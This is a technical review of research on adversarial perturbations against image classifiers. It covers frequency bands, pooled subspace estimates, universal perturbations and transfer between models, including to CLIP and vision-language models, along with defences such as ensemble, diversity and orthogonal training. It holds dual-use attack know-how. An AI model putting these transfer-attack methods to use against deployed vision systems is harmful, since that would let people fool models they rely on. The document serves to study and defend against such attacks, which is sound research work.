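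The advantage seems to come from the training data. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured how far images are from the decision boundary within different frequency bands. For networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close at low frequencies and far away at high ones. For CIFAR-10, the distances were more even. They then swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. The pattern of distances largely reversed for MNIST and ImageNet, which wouldn't have happened if the architecture alone caused it. When they measured along random orthogonal directions instead, the differences disappeared, because every random subspace contains a little of each frequency.

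They also built a 100-dimensional dataset in which only one direction separated the two classes. In a network trained on it, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that direction and 12.4 within the other 99 dimensions. An attacker confined to one well-chosen dimension can therefore succeed with a smaller perturbation than one who can use all the others.

*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) tested individual wave patterns, each a one-dimensional subspace. Convolutional networks were sensitive to hundreds of these patterns regardless of the input image, while changes to single pixels almost never fooled them. Because the patterns are orthogonal, the result is closer to a count of separate directions than the results of most experiments of this design. Fully connected networks were more resistant, so sensitivity also depends on the architecture.

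### The same subspace on several models

Most of these experiments attack one model at a time. Even if two models fail inside the same subspace, an attack on one needn't transfer to the other, because their gradients can easily be at right angles in 2,352 dimensions.

The main exception is *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019), which confined ImageNet attacks to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of dimensions in each case, and tested the perturbations on other models. Low frequencies always worked best, so the benefit can't come simply from a smaller search space.

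Low-frequency attacks also transferred better than unrestricted ones to models with defences, even with only 18% of the dimensions, but not between ordinary models. Sharma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training had protected the defended models mainly at higher frequencies. Consistent with this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the boundary furthest away at high frequencies. The transfer tests on defended models covered 20 pairs of source and target, but all five targets contained the same adversarially trained classifier, four of them with an added preprocessing step, so the evidence is narrower than the number of pairs suggests. The low-frequency perturbations were also visible at the budget used, 16/255.

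On CIFAR-10, a smaller subspace made transfer worse. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network both directly and with perturbations computed on a separately trained copy. As they cut the subspace from 3,072 dimensions to 48, the network's error rate fell from 54.6% to 26.5% under the direct attack and from 38.1% to 20.0% under the transferred one. The network misclassified 12.9% of images without any attack. Above that baseline, the transferred attack added between 47% and 60% as many errors as the direct attack at every subspace size, with no steady trend. Reducing the number of dimensions therefore seems to have reduced transfer mainly by weakening the attack itself.

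More recent papers disagree about which frequencies different models share. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports that its perturbations transfer strongly across architectures and are concentrated at low frequencies, though it analysed the frequencies of finished perturbations and didn't vary them. *IDATA* (2026) restricted the attack to the low frequencies of an image generator's internal representation, which gave a better balance between transfer and visibility than perturbing the whole representation. But *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) finds that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples cause the errors in convolutional networks, and the low and middle ones cause them in transformers. A frequency band that works well against one architecture may therefore work poorly against another.

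In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, succeeded 79% of the time when confined to low frequencies and 82% when confined to high ones. But the perturbation budget of 8/255 may have been larger than the attacks needed in either band. If so, the similar success rates are little evidence of which band the models are more sensitive to.

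## Subspaces estimated from many images and many models

Researchers can also estimate an adversarial subspace from a pool of perturbations collected from many images, attacks or models. They make each perturbation one row of a matrix, compute the singular value decomposition, and count the leading directions needed to reach a chosen share, often 90%, of the pool's total squared length. This is easy for networks of any size, but the count depends on choices unrelated to the network.

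### How the cutoff and the sample affect the count

Suppose that each of N perturbations has length 1. Half of its squared length lies along a direction common to all images, and the other half lies along a direction unique to its image and orthogonal to all the other directions. The leading singular direction of the pool then accounts for 1/2 + 1/(2N) of the total squared length, and each of the other N − 1 singular directions accounts for 1/(2N).

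| Perturbations in the pool | Directions for 50% | Directions for 90% | Directions for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 80 | 98 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 800 | 980 |

The pool has one dimension at a 50% cutoff and 8, 80 or 800 at a 90% cutoff, where the count depends only on the number of images. Perturbations with nothing in common would need 9, 90 or 900 directions at the 90% cutoff, so a pooled count is hard to interpret without the number of perturbations in the pool.

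The estimated dimension also depends on the attack. For example, a linear two-class classifier for 784-pixel images might have an adversarial dimension k of 25 at every image. The smallest perturbations all lie along the classifier's single gradient line, so pooling them gives one dimension. If the researcher instead pools full GAAS sets, each rotated at random around the gradient, only 1/25 (4%) of the squared length lies along that line. The other 96% spreads over the remaining 783 dimensions, so with enough images a 90% cutoff gives about 700 dimensions.

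Neither count is close to 25. Pooling hides how many directions work at any single image.

### Directions that many images share

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a pooled decomposition to explain why universal perturbations exist. Random perturbations fooled their network on 10% of images. Perturbations drawn at random from the low-dimensional subspace spanned by the leading singular directions did better, though not as well as those from their algorithm, which searches for the direction that fools the most images. They argued that this subspace also explains why a few images are enough to build a perturbation that works on many others. They called their universal perturbations "doubly-universal" because they also worked on other networks.

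In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) studied what networks use these directions for. They computed perturbations with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and stacked them in a matrix. They then projected images onto the span of the leading singular directions and measured the network's accuracy on the projected images. They repeated this with the directions in reverse order.

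In many cases, a relatively small number of leading directions was enough to determine the network's prediction, while the same number of trailing directions preserved much less accuracy. Jetley and colleagues conclude that a network classifies images using the same directions in which it is easiest to fool. The accuracy curves for training and test images were nearly identical over the leading directions and diverged only over the less important ones, so the leading directions aren't a product of overfitting in the usual sense.

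They also ran DeepFool inside each subspace. It needed small perturbations in subspaces that preserved the recognisable content of the images and large ones in the others. This supports their conclusion, but a subspace that contains most of an image's content should preserve accuracy whether or not it came from adversarial perturbations. Comparing each subspace with one of equal dimension spanned by the leading principal components of the images would show whether that origin matters.

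Jetley and colleagues found one direction for a CIFAR-10 network that looks like faint diamond-shaped striping. Adding it to an image of almost any class moves the network's prediction towards "frog", and so does subtracting it, so the loss curves strongly along this direction. They found the same rough symmetry along many other directions. They suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign of a pattern because natural objects can be lighter or darker than their background, as with a white or black bird against a blue sky. MNIST may be an exception, since its digits always have the same contrast with their background.

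The network's response to such a direction also depended little on the rest of the image. Its score for a class was approximately a function of the image's component along the direction plus a function of everything else. If that holds, one pattern can push almost any image into the same class, which would explain why universal perturbations tend to move images of all kinds into a few dominant classes.

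Jetley and colleagues tested perturbations on a modified copy of the same network, rather than on independently trained networks. They took AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, and added a step that shrinks each picture from 227 pixels a side to 100 and enlarges it again, which lowered accuracy from 57.8% to 48.1%. DeepFool perturbations computed on the original network changed the label of only 41.7% of pictures after this step. These perturbations barely cross the decision boundary, so losing even a little of their length can undo them, and the low rate doesn't show that most of the adversarial directions had disappeared. When the researchers made the perturbations ten times as long, still only about 1.5% of the length of a typical image, the rate rose to 88.3%.

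The shared direction is more effective for some classes than for others. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) computes one perturbation for each class and finds that it points in much the same direction as one-step perturbations of individual images. These perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 46% of ImageNet images on average, but on fewer than 20% of images in 77 classes and more than 80% in 37 classes. The rate for a given class differed by only 11 percentage points on average between two architectures. Similar rates don't establish that the architectures share directions, because some classes may be easier to confuse with others.

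The same paper found no direction shared across images in adversarially trained models. The perturbations that fool these models differ more from one image to the next, so describing a pool of them would take more directions. A pooled count would therefore give these harder-to-fool networks a higher adversarial dimension, even though adversarial training should lower the adversarial dimension k at each image.

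### A fixed direction with a free size

A singular value decomposition treats a perturbation and its reverse the same, so the leading direction of a pool of perturbations may make a poor universal perturbation. Suppose two images have loss gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and the perturbation's length is limited to 1. The leading singular direction is (1, 0), which accounts for 90% of the gradients' total squared length. Adding it raises the first image's loss by 3 and lowers the second's by 3. The best fixed perturbation for both images is (0, 1), which raises each loss by 1. An attacker who can reverse the sign for each image can use (1, 0) to raise both losses by 3.

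Choi and Farnia (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Directions*, studied attacks that fix the direction for all images but let the size vary. They connected the search for the best direction to principal component analysis (PCA), a singular value decomposition usually done after subtracting the pool's average. The connection is direct in the linear approximation, where the direction with the largest average squared effect on the loss is the leading eigenvector of the gradient covariance matrix that Dohmatob and colleagues used.

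Choi and Farnia use game theory to analyze transfer, treating the attacker and the classifier as players. They look for a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of fixed choices where neither player gains by changing only its own. They prove that under mild assumptions the game has no such equilibrium when the attacker must use one fixed perturbation, but can have one when the attacker fixes only the direction. They take the lack of an equilibrium as a sign that a standard universal perturbation is tailored to one classifier and transfers poorly to others.

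In experiments on several image datasets, universal directions transferred better than standard universal perturbations computed from gradients. Some of that advantage may come from adapting the perturbation's size to each image, which should also make the attack stronger on the source model. Testing whether the directions themselves are more widely shared would require comparing the two attacks at equal success rates on the source model.

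*X-Transfer Attacks*, by Huang, Erfani and colleagues, reports a single perturbation that fools many versions of CLIP, a family of networks trained to match pictures with captions. The same perturbation also fools larger vision-language models built on CLIP, and it works across different images, tasks and domains, so wide transfer doesn't require a large shared subspace.

### Learned sets of directions

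An attacker can mix a fixed set of directions differently for each image, an approach that falls between using the same perturbation on all images and computing a separate one for each. *Adversarial Dictionary Learning* calls this set a dictionary and learns its entries, each of which is a universal attack, together with how to mix them for each image. New perturbations built from the dictionary transferred well to networks with other architectures. *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space* extended the approach with two algorithms based on stochastic gradients and tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It presents the method as a compromise between attacks fitted to one image, which work well on the source model but transfer poorly, and universal attacks, which succeed less often.

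Training the directions avoids a weakness of the singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much squared length they explain rather than by how much they help fool the network. A direction with a small singular value can matter a lot if the network is very sensitive to it.

Liu and Canu (2025), in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, learn the directions with a greedy algorithm. They represent each perturbation as a weighted sum of the learned directions, followed by a non-linear projection. Because of the projection, the number of learned directions can be smaller than the rank of the perturbations. For example, if the only direction is (1, 0.5) and the projection caps every entry at 0.6, a weight of 1 gives (0.6, 0.5) and a weight of 0.6 gives (0.6, 0.3). These two perturbations aren't parallel, so together they have rank two, although one direction produced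 both.

From experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Liu and Canu conclude that the adversarial space is embedded in the much larger space of all images. They also found that a space learned on one network is "model-agnostic". The strength of this finding depends on which model the attacker uses to choose the weights that combine the space's directions into a perturbation. If the attacker computes them on the source model and the perturbation fools the target, the attack has transferred. Success with weights fitted on the target shows only that the target is also vulnerable to some directions in the space.

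Their most specific claim is that the space learned on an ordinary network is a subset of the space learned on a robust one. They infer that the underlying cause of adversarial examples is the data distribution, not the particular network. The subset claim fits the finding that adversarially trained models lack a direction common to all images, since a robust network's perturbations would then take more directions to describe.

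This makes it harder to apply the idea that higher-dimensional adversarial subspaces make transfer more likely. If Liu and Canu are right, the robust network has the larger pooled space, but at a fixed perturbation budget it should be harder to fool and have fewer adversarial directions at each image. Containment, like the overlap of Fisher subspaces, also doesn't depend on the sign of a direction, so it doesn't guarantee transfer.

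Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used the idea that networks share such a space to improve attacks. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and reconstructs them, on gradients from a reference model. They then attacked other models by trial and error, drawing random trial directions only from the autoencoder's compressed space. This made several existing attacks more efficient and more successful, even when the reference model had a different architecture and training data from the target.

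The improvement is only indirect evidence that gradients of different models lie in related low-dimensional spaces. Guo and colleagues found that restricting the trial directions to low frequencies also helps such attacks, without any reference model. Measuring what the models share beyond a common sensitivity to smooth patterns would require comparing this improvement with the improvement from a low-frequency subspace of the same size.

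### Many attacks on a single image

In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) instead pooled perturbations of a single image across source models and attacks. For each of three randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, they used 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms to make 264 adversarial versions, grouped these by how the source models had been trained, and ran PCA on each group.

For adversarially trained source models, about 15 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance in the perturbations, whether the models were trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations. In both groups, and in a third group trained to withstand blur, noise and other corruptions, the first component alone accounted for about 20%. The perturbations from normally trained models were the least concentrated.

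The count of 15 dimensions is not enough on its own to show that different models share directions. Each of the three robust groups had about 44 perturbations, from 11 attacks on each of four source models. If these had been orthogonal and equally long, it would have taken 39 dimensions to explain 90% of the variance after subtracting the average. But the 11 attacks on any one model probably produced similar perturbations, since they all follow that model's gradients, and this similarity would lower the count. If each model's perturbations formed a tight cluster and the four clusters were orthogonal, three dimensions would explain nearly all the variance even though the models shared no directions.

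The normal group had 12 source models and so about 132 perturbations, which would raise its count even if its models were as similar to one another as the robust ones. Its models were also more varied, including small convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP. Among the robust models, one ℓ∞ model and one ℓ2 model had the same architecture and came from the same earlier paper.

Another drawback of PCA is that it usually subtracts the average perturbation before measuring variance. This removes any component that is identical in all the perturbations, even though such a component is the most widely shared.

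Cosines between individual perturbations are easier to interpret. Sitawarin and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.17 between perturbations from the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups, and 0.04 within the normal group. For unrelated perturbations of CIFAR-10 images, the cosines would average zero, with a spread of about 0.018, so the normally trained models' perturbations had a little in common on average. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that this low similarity doesn't explain why a defence trained on attacks from one normal model also works against attacks from others.

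The purpose of the analysis was to understand PubDef, a defence that trains a network on perturbations computed on a few public models. A network trained this way on attacks from four source models, one from each group, correctly classified 88.6% of CIFAR-10 images under the strongest of the 264 attacks. Accuracy fell when one source model was left out, to 83.4% without the normal model, 80.6% without the ℓ∞ model, 60.1% without the ℓ2 model and 56.9% without the corruption-robust model.

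Sitawarin and colleagues take this asymmetry as a sign that perturbations from the normal and ℓ∞ groups are effectively "subsets" of those from the other two. For the normal group, this agrees with Liu and Canu's claim that robust networks have the larger space. But the ℓ∞ models are also robust, and their perturbations are subsets by the same test, so robustness alone doesn't explain the pattern.

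### Comparing subspaces by their principal angles

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions orthogonal to the first pair, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. If the columns of matrices U and V are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the angles.

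For example, suppose one model is sensitive to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and another to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so the two planes share one direction exactly and are about 53 degrees apart in the other. The average cosine is 0.8, and the average squared cosine, which Wu and colleagues used in their theorem on shared sensitive subspaces, is 0.68.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, used principal angles to compare networks that predict activity in the human visual cortex. They fitted a linear readout from one layer of each of 14 pretrained networks to brain scans of people looking at photographs. All 14 predicted the scans about equally well. For each network and photograph, they then computed how the predicted responses of 50 small volumes of brain tissue change with each pixel. The singular vectors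 of the resulting 50-row matrix span the network's "perturbation subspace" at that photograph.

The subspaces of standard networks barely overlapped. The cosine between the leading directions of two networks was near zero, and the average cosine of the principal angles between their subspaces was low. One-step perturbations that strongly changed one network's predictions had little effect on the others. The subspaces of adversarially trained networks overlapped more with one another, but only modestly with those of standard networks.

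Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 150,528-dimensional space have an average cosine of about 0.015, so an overlap that looks negligible on a scale from 0 to 1 may still be several times what chance would produce. The average also weights all 50 directions equally, including those that barely affect the predictions. The adversarially trained networks were all versions of ResNet-50 that differed in how strongly they had been trained against perturbations, while the standard networks had many different architectures. Some of the greater overlap among the adversarially trained networks may therefore come from their shared architecture.

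*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found a similar pattern in image classifiers. McNeal and Ratan Murty's networks predict brain responses instead of class labels, so their low transfer rates don't apply directly to classifiers.

McNeal and Ratan Murty's result is also compatible with Liu and Canu's claim, because they compared subspaces at one image at a time, while Liu and Canu learned theirs from a whole dataset. Two networks can use the same directions over a dataset and still use different ones at any given image. If one 50-dimensional subspace contained another, the two would be identical and every cosine would be 1, which is far from what McNeal and Ratan Murty found between robust and standard networks.

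Adversarial training thus seems to make a single network's perturbations less similar across images, but to make different networks' perturbations of the same image more similar.

### Pixels and hidden layers

All these comparisons between models require a common set of coordinates. Two networks that take the same images as input share the same pixel axes, but the units in their hidden layers, which lie between the pixels and the final scores, need not correspond.

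Adversarial perturbations also look low-dimensional in hidden layers. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) subtracts a convolutional network's activations for the original image from its activations for the perturbed one. A few linear components accounted for most of the difference, and the fewest were needed for attacks that alter only a patch of the image. This describes the effect of pixel perturbations inside one network and does not show whether the components would mean anything in another.

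Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, tested whether perturbations optimised directly on a hidden layer transfer. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, varying only the random seed. They then chose 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make one or more source networks assign all 20 to another chosen class. They added the perturbation to the pixels in one version of the experiment and to the activations of a hidden layer in the other.

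Both kinds of perturbation fooled the source networks. The pixel perturbations worked about as well or slightly less well on networks not used in the search, but the hidden-layer perturbations largely failed on them. Those made at the first of the four layers tested sometimes partly transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations haven't diverged much by that layer. Using up to seven source networks or a larger budget made no apparent difference.

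Gupta and colleagues also give a short proof for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose the first network's score is a weighted sum of its two hidden activations, with weights (3, 1). The second network stores the first activation with its sign reversed and uses the weights (−3, 1), so it gives the same score for every picture, and any change to the pixels affects both scores equally. The hidden-layer perturbation of length 1 that raises the first network's score the most points along (3, 1) and raises it by 3.16. Adding the same perturbation to the second network's activations lowers its score by 2.53.

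If a random rotation relates the hidden layers of two networks, a perturbation of the hidden units that raises one network's score is equally likely to raise or lower the other's when added to the same units there. With H hidden units, its effect on the second network is typically about 1/√H of its effect on the first, or 4% for 512 units. Two networks that share every adversarial direction in pixel space can therefore share almost none in a hidden layer when the layers are compared unit by unit.

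The experiment is better evidence about hidden layers than about small pixel perturbations. The ℓ∞ budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest budget allowed changes of 64 brightness steps, eight times the usual limit on CIFAR-10, and the largest allowed the attacker to replace the whole image. Perturbations of that size could transfer just because they make the image look like the target class.

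## Interventions that shrink the shared subspace

To test whether sharing fewer adversarial directions makes attacks transfer less often, researchers have to change the models' training method or data, then measure both the number of shared directions and the transfer rate. Such a change can reduce transfer by making the target model harder to fool or by making the two models' gradients less aligned. If it does both, the experiment can't show which effect reduced transfer.

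### Adversarial training on ImageNet

In 2017, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues counted adversarial directions for three versions of Inception v3 that differed only in their training. The first was trained in the ordinary way. Kurakin and others had trained the second on images perturbed by one-step attacks on the network itself. The third had ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the perturbations come from attacks on other networks that stay fixed, here an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet.

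For each version, they took 500 correctly classified images and built ℓ∞ sets of orthogonal perturbations from Hadamard patterns. The budgets were 4, 10 and 16 steps on the 256-level brightness scale, and they looked for at most 100 directions per image. To measure transfer, they computed 20 attacks on networks not used in the training and recorded the highest error rate any attack caused at a budget of 16.

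| Training | Error without attack | Error under its own one-step attack | Worst error under transferred attacks | Orthogonal fooling directions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | over 50 for 30% of images |
| Own one-step attacks | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | at budgets of 10 and 16, none for about 80% of images and 90 or more for most of the rest |
| Ensemble | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% | large numbers for only a small fraction of images |

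The ensemble-trained network had fewer large cones than the ordinary one and was also harder to fool with transferred attacks. The network in the second row fits this pattern less well, because it resisted its own one-step attack but made more errors under attacks computed on other networks, which should be less suited to its weaknesses.

### Why a count of zero can mislead

The explanation is gradient masking, in which a network's input gradient stops pointing towards the perturbations that still fool it. Suppose that changing one pixel raises the loss slightly and then has no further effect, while changing a second pixel has no effect at first but raises the loss steeply after a few brightness steps. The gradient at the original image points entirely along the first pixel, so an attack that follows it fails. A set of directions built around that gradient may fail too, even though changing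 the second pixel is enough to fool the network.

Training on one-step attacks encourages gradient masking. This training computes perturbations from the network's own gradient, so the network can lower its training loss either by resisting perturbations or by making its gradient a poor guide to them. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found several signs of the second outcome. Besides the longer gradient and sharper curvature described earlier, the one-step attack reached only 7% of the multi-step attack's loss, compared with 19% on the ordinary network. Perturbations computed on the masked network also fooled undefended networks less often.

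They then used half the budget on a random step before computing the gradient, which raised the masked network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack that followed the network's own gradient in both of its steps raised the error only to 58.3%.

These error rates suggest that the count missed fooling perturbations for roughly a third or more of the correctly classified images. The network misclassified at most 22% of the images before the attack, so the random-start attack must have fooled it on at least 55% of the images it had classified correctly. At the same budget, the count found adversarial directions for only about 20% of correctly classified images.

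Masking may also explain why the network had either no directions or at least 90. In a set of 100, each perturbation opposes the gradient's sign at nearly half of the pixels. If the gradient carries little information, the set is much like 100 random patterns. An image that random patterns can push over the boundary will then show nearly 100 directions, and other images will show none. Averaging over images would hide this split. If 20% of images had 90 directions and the rest had none, the average would be 18. The ordinary network has over 50 directions at 30% of images, and those images alone bring its average above 15.

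Tramèr and colleagues found a related effect on MNIST. When one of two networks was adversarially trained, the average distance between their boundaries in the adversarial direction grew only from 0.32 to 0.63, so an attack of length 5 was still long enough to cross both boundaries. Adversarial training protected the network mainly against attacks that used its own gradient.

Ensemble adversarial training reduces masking because the network can't influence perturbations that come from fixed outside networks. On the ensemble-trained network, the one-step attack reached 13% of the multi-step loss, which is between the other two figures. This network's count is therefore more believable than the masked network's, but probably still too low.

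Multi-step and random-start attacks with full access to the ensemble-trained network caused about as many errors as they did on the masked network. If the ensemble-trained network's error under the two-step attack was also near 58%, at least 45% of the images it had classified correctly had a fooling perturbation. This is compatible with the count, since an image can have a few adversarial directions without a large cone of them, but it means the network had not become robust.

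The transfer result also has a simpler explanation than dimension. Ensemble adversarial training teaches the network to resist attacks from other networks, so that resistance could improve regardless of any change in the number of adversarial directions. When the researchers added a third outside network to the training, the worst transferred error hardly changed (33.4%), but the error under the network's own one-step attack rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. They attribute the increase to the smaller share of the network's own perturbations in training.

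The ranking was the same for Inception ResNet v2, whose highest error on transferred attacks was 44.4% after ordinary training, 34.5% after training on its own attacks and 27.0% after ensemble training. The benefit was less consistent on MNIST, where a fully connected network's highest error on transferred attacks rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with perturbations from one outside network but fell to 29.8% with perturbations from three.

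The ImageNet experiment measured each network's own adversarial dimension, but not the dimension it shared with a source network. It therefore tests whether networks with fewer adversarial directions are harder to attack with perturbations made on another network, but it can't distinguish the effect of sharing fewer directions from that of being more robust in general.

### Training an ensemble to have different gradients

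*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, by Kariyappa and Qureshi, aimed at the shared directions themselves. They trained five networks together and combined their outputs, so that a successful attack would usually have to fool several of them. Their method, diversity training, adds a penalty to the usual loss when the networks' input gradients point the same way. The penalty, called the gradient alignment loss, is

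GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gᵢ, gⱼ)),

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of two networks at the same image and the sum covers every pair. The formula is a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine among the pairs, which gradient descent would reduce only slowly. Five networks form ten pairs, so the GAL is 3.30 if all the gradients are identical and 2.30 if they are all at right angles. For just two networks, it is simply their cosine.

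Kariyappa and Qureshi use the cosine between the networks' gradients to measure how much their adversarial subspaces overlap. It is only a proxy, because in the linear approximation two equally fragile networks with orthogonal gradients still share half as many adversarial directions as each has alone. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), which reviews later ensemble defences, describes the link between aligned gradients and a larger shared subspace as Kariyappa and Qureshi's hypothesis.

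Training with this penalty required two adjustments. The researchers replaced ordinary ReLUs with leaky ones, which have a small slope for negative inputs, because ordinary ReLUs make many gradient entries zero and leave the penalty little to adjust. They also added random noise to some of the training images so that the gradients would differ both at each image and near it.

The attacks used to test the ensembles were computed on separately trained ensembles of the same architecture. For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks rose from 8.8% to 35.0%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 85.1% to 82.4%. For ensembles of 20-layer ResNets, the lowest accuracy rose from 8.6% to 50.0%, while accuracy without an attack fell by about five points.

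Most of the protection disappeared when the perturbation budget was raised to 0.09, where the convolutional ensemble's lowest accuracy was 2.8% without diversity training and 5.6% with it. If diversity training had removed all the shared directions, a larger budget would not have helped the attacker this much. The result is more consistent with a reduction in the number of shared directions, which a larger budget can reverse.

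The diverse ensemble's GAAS count was lower at all three budgets tested (0.03, 0.06 and 0.09). The count measures directions that fool the whole ensemble, not those shared by particular pairs of networks. The lower count also follows partly from the training. Averaging five orthogonal gradients of equal length gives a gradient only 45% as long as each one. If the required loss increase stays the same, the ℓ2 formula gives the ensemble a fifth as many directions as it would have with identical gradients.

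The count could also be too low because of masking. The researchers tested only transferred attacks, so they don't know how well the diverse ensemble resists an attacker who has full access to it. They also left attacks computed on a diverse ensemble to future work, although an attacker who knew about the defence could train such an ensemble.

Ensemble adversarial training worked better than diversity training in the same tests. At a budget of 0.03, it raised the convolutional ensemble's lowest accuracy to 59.9%, and combining the two methods raised it to 66.9%. Separating the gradients with diversity training therefore still helped networks that had already learned to resist outside attacks, but much less than it helped networks with no other defence.

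*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) trains the networks in an ensemble to assign different probabilities to the wrong labels, without constraining their gradients directly. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes a rating of how far an ensemble's gradients diverge and reports that robustness varies with this rating. This correlation can't separate the effect of the angle between gradients from other effects of the training.

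### Near-zero cosines that did not stop transfer

In *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues trained single networks instead of ensembles. They penalized the cosine between each network's gradients and those of an ordinary reference network with the same architecture, then tested the new network on attacks computed on the reference. The same perturbations could be tested on an ordinary second network, so differences in the attack's strength on the reference can't explain the results.

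The table compares two CIFAR-10 architectures. Its last column gives the fooling rate of a multi-step momentum attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) on images the networks classified correctly before the attack.

| Architecture | Cosine between ordinary networks | Cosine after orthogonal training | Accuracy, ordinary and orthogonal | Orthogonal network fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.38 | 0.007 | 90.5%, 86.2% | 34.1% |
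| ResNet-20 | 0.13 | 0.002 | 91.4%, 88.0% | 76.8% |

The fooling rate was about 56 percentage points lower for the orthogonal VGG-11 than for an ordinary second VGG-11, but only 22 points lower for the orthogonal ResNet-20. Each of the four attacks still fooled the orthogonal ResNet-20 between 69% and 77% of the time. The linear approximation predicts that a step along an orthogonal gradient won't transfer, yet a one-step sign attack fooled this network on 74% of images.

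The low cosines are averages, so they may be misleading. If the cosine were 0.3 for half the images and −0.3 for the other half, the average would be zero, but attacks might still transfer on the first half. The penalty doesn't prevent this, since it also uses the average of the signed cosines. The networks' gradients may also be orthogonal at the original image but align farther from it, where a large perturbation would move the image.

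ResNet-20 may have been easier to fool. Reducing unperturbed images to one bit per colour value changed ResNet-20's prediction on 71.8% of them and VGG-11's on 43.9%. That operation uses neither network's gradient, so the difference suggests that ResNet-20 was more sensitive to changes in general. An attack needs less alignment to succeed against a more sensitive network, which would also explain why attacks on ordinary ResNet-20s transferred almost perfectly despite a cosine of only 0.13. Jalwana and colleagues instead suspect the network's skip connections, which carry signals past some layers and which earlier work had linked to transfer.

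On ImageNet, strengthening the penalty on VGG-16 reduced the average cosine from 0.35 to 0.012 and then 0.002, and transfer fell with it. This graded response is evidence that the gradients play a role. But accuracy also fell, from 58.1% after ordinary retraining to 53.2% with the strongest penalty. None of these experiments counted adversarial directions. Without direct attacks on the orthogonal networks, we also cannot tell how much their own robustness changed.

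*TRS* (2021) gives a geometric reason why orthogonal gradients aren't enough. Two networks' decision boundaries can nearly coincide and still be at right angles almost everywhere. For example, two zigzag lines can follow the same path across a page with their segments perpendicular, one sloping up wherever the other slopes down. Anything that moves well past one line also crosses the other.

Such boundaries have to turn sharply. The paper therefore also requires smoothness, meaning that the gradient can't change too quickly between points. It proves that adversarial examples transfer poorly between smooth models with orthogonal gradients. Its training method penalises both alignment between the models' gradients and rapid changes in each model's gradient.

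### Robust models with more transfer between them

Making each network less sensitive can also raise the transfer rate between networks. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) limited how much each layer of a ResNet-18 could enlarge a change in its input. This caps the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a small change to an image. Tighter limits made individual networks more robust, but a larger share of the perturbations that fooled one network also fooled another. In the linear approximation, greater robustness means a smaller adversarial dimension, so the dimension probably fell while the transfer rate rose.

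Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conjecture that the limit makes the networks' boundaries more similar. They support this with an inequality showing that an attack can increase the difference between two networks' losses by at most 2Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. But if L is very small, the attack barely changes either loss and probably fails on both networks, so similar losses don't necessarily mean more transfer.

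Their transfer rate, like the one used throughout this report, counts only perturbations that fool the source, which can create a selection effect. Suppose an attack fools an ordinary source on 90 images and the target on 45 of them, a rate of 50%. If more robust training reduces these numbers to 40 and 30, the rate rises to 75%, although fewer images fool both networks. The remaining images are likely the easiest to perturb for any network, so part of the rise in transfer could come from this change in the mix of images.

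The researchers then added a penalty to keep the networks' most sensitive directions apart. For a linear layer, the leading singular vector is the input direction that the layer magnifies most. Their method, also called LOTOS, feeds one network's leading vector into the corresponding layer of another network and penalises a large response. Penalising only the first layer, where the vectors are patterns of pixels, worked about as well as penalising every convolutional layer. Using 15 singular vectors instead of one reduced transfer by less than one additional percentage point. The researchers explain this with a theorem showing that, in simple convolutional layers, suppressing the response to the leading vector also limits the response to the next ones.

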